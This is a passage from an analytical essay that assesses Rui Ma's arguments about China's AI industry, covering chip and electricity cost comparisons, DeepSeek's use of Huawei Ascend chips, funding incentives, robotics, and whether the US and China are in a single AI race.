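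Ma's narrower claim has held up well. Later in 2025 she shared Macquarie's estimate that by 2030 China's AI sector would need only 1% to 5% as much power as the country had added in the previous five years, compared with 50% to 70% for the US. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, November 2026) still treated electricity as China's main strength.

In her follow-up essay, *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, Ma introduces and translates an article by the Chinese firm Weijin Research. Her summary says the United States added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023 and China added 429. Her date is off by one year, because the Weijin article, published in November 2025, gives those figures for "last year". The eightfold gap also exaggerates the difference in usable electricity, because most of China's new capacity was solar and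 wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum output.

Tom's Hardware raised a different objection, that many Chinese data centres stood idle or underused. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the idea that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. They count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. So China has over 40% as much capacity as the United States, while Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

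### What the electricity costs

The Weijin article asks whether cheap power makes up for inefficient chips. CloudMatrix uses about 1.87 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP and Nvidia's GB200 system about 0.81. Subsidised power in China's computing hubs costs about 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and American industry pays 9.1 cents on average:

(1.87 ÷ 0.81) × (5.6 ÷ 9.1) ≈ 2.31 × 0.62 ≈ 1.4

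The Chinese operator pays about 1.4 times as much for the electricity behind each FLOP. Ma's summary correctly gives this as "around 140%" of the American cost, but the article's closing lines misstate it as "140% more electricity per FLOP". The Chinese operator uses about 130% more electricity per FLOP and pays about 40% more for it.

The result depends heavily on the subsidised price. Elsewhere in the article, Weijin puts the yearly electricity bill of a one-gigawatt Chinese data centre at 8 to 9 billion yuan. Running at one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so that bill implies a price of about 1 yuan, or 14 cents, per kilowatt-hour. Cooling might explain part of the difference from 5.6 cents. But at 14 cents, the Chinese cost would be about three and a half times the American one.

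The difference in electricity costs is small compared with the price of the chips. A training run of LongCat's size on CloudMatrix, at 30% of rated speed, would use about $1 million of electricity at the subsidised price. A run of the same size on Nvidia's GB200 would use about $700,000 of electricity at American prices. At Epoch AI's assumed price, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would cost $1 billion, so an extra $300,000 for power would hardly deter a lab that can get the chips.

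Cunningham estimates that Huawei's newer 950DT uses about as much energy per token for inference as Nvidia's GB300, while the older 910C uses three times as much. At Weijin's prices, a Chinese company with 950DTs would pay about 40% less for electricity per token than an American one with GB300s. This figure is modelled and doesn't apply to training, where Huawei's disadvantage is much larger. Most Ascends already in use are also older models. The parity may be brief, since Nvidia says its next generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the GB300's generation.

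### Six to twelve months later

Rui Ma forecast that six to twelve months would show whether the chip gap was widening, narrowing or becoming more uneven. Her essay is undated, but she probably wrote it in late April or May 2026, soon after her April trips. The six-month mark therefore fell around early November and the twelve-month mark falls in spring 2027, so readers can now begin to check her forecast.

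Inference has moved in Huawei's favour. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Western hardware still handled most of DeepSeek's tokens. By December 2026, DeepSeek was running substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950s, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. These are good speeds for a commercial service, but DeepSeek reported them itself. A Chinese report on the same release, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), adds that 97.2% of the input tokens came from a cache, so the chips had to process only about one in 36 from scratch. DeepSeek didn't say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips.

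DeepSeek plans to use many more of these chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes an order for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. They would match roughly 50,000 GB300s for inference but only 16,000 to 20,000 for training, by Cunningham's ratios. The order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate of this year's production of the chip. Delivery may take more than a year, according to Сизов's *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report.

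Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek will train its models on Huawei's chips. One of Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT. It had tried to train earlier models on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia. Two months later, 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) cited unnamed people in the supply chain as saying that DeepSeek would pre-train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) calls this a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or one set of sources may be wrong. Beijing's decision to let in some H200s for training suggests that Chinese officials don't yet think domestic chips are good enough for it.

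The gap in raw computing power is widening. The B300 already does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as an Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. So far "more uneven" describes the situation best, because Huawei is catching up in inference but falling further behind in arithmetic. Ma deserves some credit for naming that possibility, although her three options together covered almost any outcome. If DeepSeek pre-trains V5 on Ascends and publishes how long it took, that would be much stronger evidence than anything from her first seven months.

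## Is there one AI race? What Ma tells policymakers and investors

China's shortage of training chips matters most to the few companies that want to build the most capable models. A company that makes voice assistants for cars can manage with a much smaller model, and one that adapts an existing model for hospitals may never pre-train a model. "The Chinese AI market is not one race," Rui Ma wrote after her April 2026 trips. She was objecting to the habit of judging every Chinese AI company by its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

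Baichuan, whose founders came from the search company Sogou, has turned to specialised applications. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, moved into services, and other labs took on its researchers. StepFun raised $2.5 billion to focus on small and mid-sized models for cars and other devices. ByteDance supplies its Doubao assistant to about 50 car brands. Ma adds that many Chinese companies keep releasing very large models because these help with marketing and fundraising. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from such a release about what a company is trying to become.

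Her own firm's count shows less variety. Tech Buzz China's *Forget the Leaderboard* (2026), an unsigned guide to the firm's online atlas of Chinese labs, lists ten labs, including StepFun, that still work at the frontier and only two, Baichuan and 01.AI, that have left. The labs differ more in how they reach customers. Five belong to companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, whose apps hundreds of millions of people already use every day. The other five, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun, have to find their own users or sell through other companies' clouds. Ma's sentence is therefore more accurate about how Chinese AI companies make money than about what their researchers work on.

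### Progress measured by the whole system

Ma argued more broadly in July 2026, after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that China increasingly measures progress by its whole industrial system, in which a frontier model is one input. She listed five strengths that the country is trying to combine. Its manufacturers can put AI into robots and other products quickly. It has plentiful energy and keeps building data centres. It makes its own chips and links them into large systems. Its labs release open models at low prices, which encourages people to use them. The state creates demand through procurement, technical standards, financing and partnerships abroad.

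She explained the reasoning behind this to Leong (2026) in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*. She said China wants intelligence that is "too cheap to meter", partly because its customers have less money and manufacturing is a larger part of its economy. She thinks the government wants the best technology to survive and spread at falling prices, on hardware that foreigners can't cut off, and isn't trying to create a multi-trillion-dollar AI company.

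Domestic chips are an odd strength to list, since Ma says the United States has a clear lead in semiconductors. They count only in the sense that China can keep using them whatever Washington does. Her argument is also harder to check than a benchmark score. At the conference, Shanghai announced 32 AI projects worth 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion), but these are still plans. The share of factories using AI profitably would be a better test of her argument.

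Wide use at very low prices helps Chinese industry, but it doesn't pay for the next training run. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese customers pay for AI video but spend little on text models, so labs increasingly depend on sales abroad. According to the notes to an interview with Ma, AI Proem's *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era*, the willingness to pay for language models "isn't there".

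Ma also expects some industries to adopt AI faster than others. Few young people want to keep repetitive factory jobs, she writes, whereas many people turn to driving and other gig work when they lose a job. She thinks the government will therefore be more careful with robotaxis, and she cites a recent court ruling that companies can't simply dismiss staff because AI is cheaper.

### Why ChatGPT did not come from China

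People often ask Ma this question. By April 2023, when she appeared on Analyse Asia's *The Evolution of Tech Giants in China 2023 with Rui Ma* (2023), she had already asked people connected with leading Chinese labs the same question. They all told her that OpenAI itself probably hadn't known what would come of its research.

By 2026 she had developed that answer into an account of Chinese funding. Private investors in China back work that should earn money soon, and the state backs projects that take decades, such as nuclear power. OpenAI's early research had no clear measure of success, and it was too uncertain for private investors and too open-ended for a state plan.

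She attributes this to incentives. Much of the money for Chinese start-ups comes from state or partly state-owned funds. Their managers can't easily excuse losing public money, so they press companies for revenue and profit. Ma calls the usual explanation, that China is not innovative, "both lazy and wrong", and says the country has more talent than it can use. DeepSeek's core researchers all studied in China, according to Tech Buzz China's atlas, which lends some support to her view.

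The people she asked had a reason to like this explanation, because it excuses labs for missing something its inventors didn't foresee either. But others describe the funding the same way. Grace Shao, who writes the AI Proem newsletter, said in Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About* that Chinese start-ups have to prove their concept before they get money. She said only the big internet companies were backing this work before DeepSeek's success. The technology investor Kevin Xu told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek resembled a university lab, with no pressure to commercialise, and was not typical of Chinese technology companies.

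The timing also favours Ma's explanation over one based on chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first export controls and far too soon for the controls to have held back a Chinese rival. Chips matter more to where the next breakthrough comes from. David Cheng, an investor at the venture firm DCM who toured Chinese labs in 2026, heard estimates that the United States has more than ten times the effective compute of all Chinese labs combined. According to Huxiu's *美国投资人走进中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of his notes, the labs have too little compute to risk on pre-training experiments that might fail, so they concentrate on post-training and engineering. Even with a patient investor, a Chinese lab could now lack the chips for OpenAI's kind of research.

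Some investors have become more patient. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of $50 billion, according to Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China's AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026). Liang Wenfeng supplied two-fifths of the money, and outsiders supplied the remaining $4.4 billion or so without receiving voting rights. But DeepSeek was famous by then, so the deal doesn't show that anyone would have funded it before it had results, which is the only period Ma's claim covered.

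Her account also suggests a different remedy from the one some Chinese scholars prefer. Farquharson's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarises the views of Huang Ping, who accepts that China is weaker at inventing than at scaling up. He thinks heavy state spending on basic research is uneconomic and wants the government to create demand for AI applications instead. If Ma is right, the weakness comes from who is held responsible for losses, and different rules for public funds could reduce it.

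### Why robots are easier to fund

Ma thinks robotics suits Chinese investors much better than OpenAI's early research would have. Anyone can understand the goal of a machine that does useful physical work, and a company can sell simpler products while working toward it. Robot makers can also use the motors, batteries and sensors that China already produces for electric cars.

She saw this in Liuzhou, a car-making city in Guangxi, in southern China. The local government paid for a centre where workers teach humanoid robots made by UBTech, and owns part of the company through government-linked funds. UBTech also trains robots in a local car factory. Each task takes 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, and many of the recorded movements are unusable. The city hopes to sell the data to other robot companies. When Ma asked whether data from one company's robots would work on another's, people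 there seemed content to solve that problem later.

She acknowledges the waste and notes that some of the spending is circular, as it is among American AI companies. She also agrees with Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at Nvidia, that simulation and video will replace this kind of training, so Liuzhou may have paid for data that will soon lose its value. She expects Chinese cities to move their money to whatever method works.

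Ma came home from the April trips less convinced that humanoids would soon help around the house. The best ones can do backflips and recover from a push, but they are much worse at acting on their own and handling objects. In July she described the demonstrations in Shanghai as "narrow, slow and highly structured". The Shenzhen Robotics Association surveyed 119 people from the industry during the conference, and 88% thought the AI models for robots had improved. But only 39% saw many meaningful breakthroughs, and more than half said products were becoming more alike. Ma thinks robotic hands may sell first, mostly attached to ordinary factory arms.

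One maker of such hands, LinkerBot, was reportedly seeking a valuation of $6 billion. Ma repeated the figure without saying whether the company was worth it, although she wrote of "plenty of waste and hype" in the industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, counted about 150 Chinese humanoid companies and said he didn't think the market could support so many. He expected them to sell 50,000 to 100,000 robots this year, an average of 330 to 670 per company.

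### What investors can take from this

Ma told Leong that most people on her tours go to China because Chinese companies will affect their investments in other companies, even in traditional industries, and not to buy shares in the companies they visit. In robotics, she expects the first commercial successes to come from companies that put the right model into the right machine at the right cost.

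Her argument leads to other conclusions that she doesn't draw herself. If intelligence becomes nearly free, the companies that use models may profit more than those that sell them. A government that doesn't want an AI giant may also limit how much a successful lab can earn. Investors in Chinese labs are therefore betting heavily on foreign customers. MiniMax already gets more than 60% of its revenue abroad, but Cheng found that American customers often use Chinese models through American hosting companies such as Fireworks, which leaves the labs with little of the money.

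Tech Buzz China shows how the idea of a single race can mislead investors. On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, and within hours shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by about 9%. J.P. Morgan called this an overreaction. V4 ranked only fourteenth on one coding benchmark, behind a Zhipu model, and it showed that Huawei's chips could run a model of that size, which helps every Chinese lab. Selling may still have been reasonable. DeepSeek then cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% from 1 June, and a price war would hurt Zhipu and MiniMax however well their own models performed.

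### The labs that are racing

Some Chinese labs are trying to build AGI, and Ma has reported on their efforts. In March 2025 she described DeepSeek as researching superintelligence rather than selling AI. In January 2026 she relayed the AGI plans of Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie.

That same month Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next, where Tang spoke alongside leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). One question was how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance below 20% and called even 20% very optimistic, as John Liu reported for CNN. Lin evidently thought the Chinese labs were behind, but he judged them by the same standard as the American ones.

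The government's aims seem to be different. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI. The wording of official documents doesn't settle the matter. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, points out that a Beijing city policy uses the Chinese term for AGI almost interchangeably with the word for ordinary AI. Conversely, ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* warns that Chinese labs may already be taking what Silicon Valley would regard as steps towards AGI, without describing them that way.

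Ma's description of the market is compatible with a race between the two countries, because a race needs only one serious lab on each side. Most American software companies don't train frontier models either.

### When the best model matters most

People who put the frontier first usually base their argument on AI that does AI research. If a lab's models could improve their successors faster than human researchers can, a ten-month lead might grow instead of shrinking. The leader might then gain abilities in cyber-attack, weapons design or science that no number of cheap models in factories could match.

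Graylin rejects this, arguing that even a very intelligent system has to run experiments to learn new things, and experiments take time. He also thinks leads don't last. In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he notes that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. But the lead could pass between American labs alone, so this doesn't show that Chinese labs can catch up.

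Graylin's other evidence is that Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, which he thinks a government racing to AGI would have bought. Beijing has since let in a limited number for training, which weakens his point. A government that expected a long race might also refuse foreign chips to build up its own suppliers.

A narrower argument that the frontier matters does not depend on runaway self-improvement. A country whose models are the first to find serious flaws in common software can repair its own systems and break into others before anyone else knows about them. Graylin called a lead of a week or two on benchmarks "almost meaningless", but he said that a newly found flaw is most dangerous on the first day. He expects fear of retaliation to stop governments from attacking each other's power grids. That fear would do less to prevent spying, which the victim may never notice.

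Chan takes this danger more seriously, although he dislikes talk of a race as much as Ma does. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026), he described Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products. Three months later, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, he said the idea of a race "flattens everything". But he also wanted the United States to keep its lead in cyber capabilities, and thought it would be bad for the country if China were first to have a model like Mythos, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for public release. His position seems the most defensible of the three, because he treats the frontier as decisive for some purposes without assuming it is decisive for all.

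Military advantage may also depend on deployment. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country best able to "integrate new technology into war-fighting" would win, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang was warning Congress about China, and his company won defence contracts, but his argument is closer to Ma's view of industry than to the idea of a contest over benchmarks.

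Ma has said less about security. She told Leong that a quiz had classed her as a "defensive accelerationist" and that she expects AI to be most useful for defending people against bad actors and solving other problems. Even if she is right, defenders need models about as good as the attackers', so governments have a reason to track the most advanced models.

Ma doesn't say so, but her account of robotics implies that a government that tracks only the best models could miss a Chinese lead in robots. Chip controls would also do less to slow a company that puts small models into cars than a lab that trains the largest ones. And if patient private money made ChatGPT possible, the United States has an advantage that export controls didn't create and don't protect.
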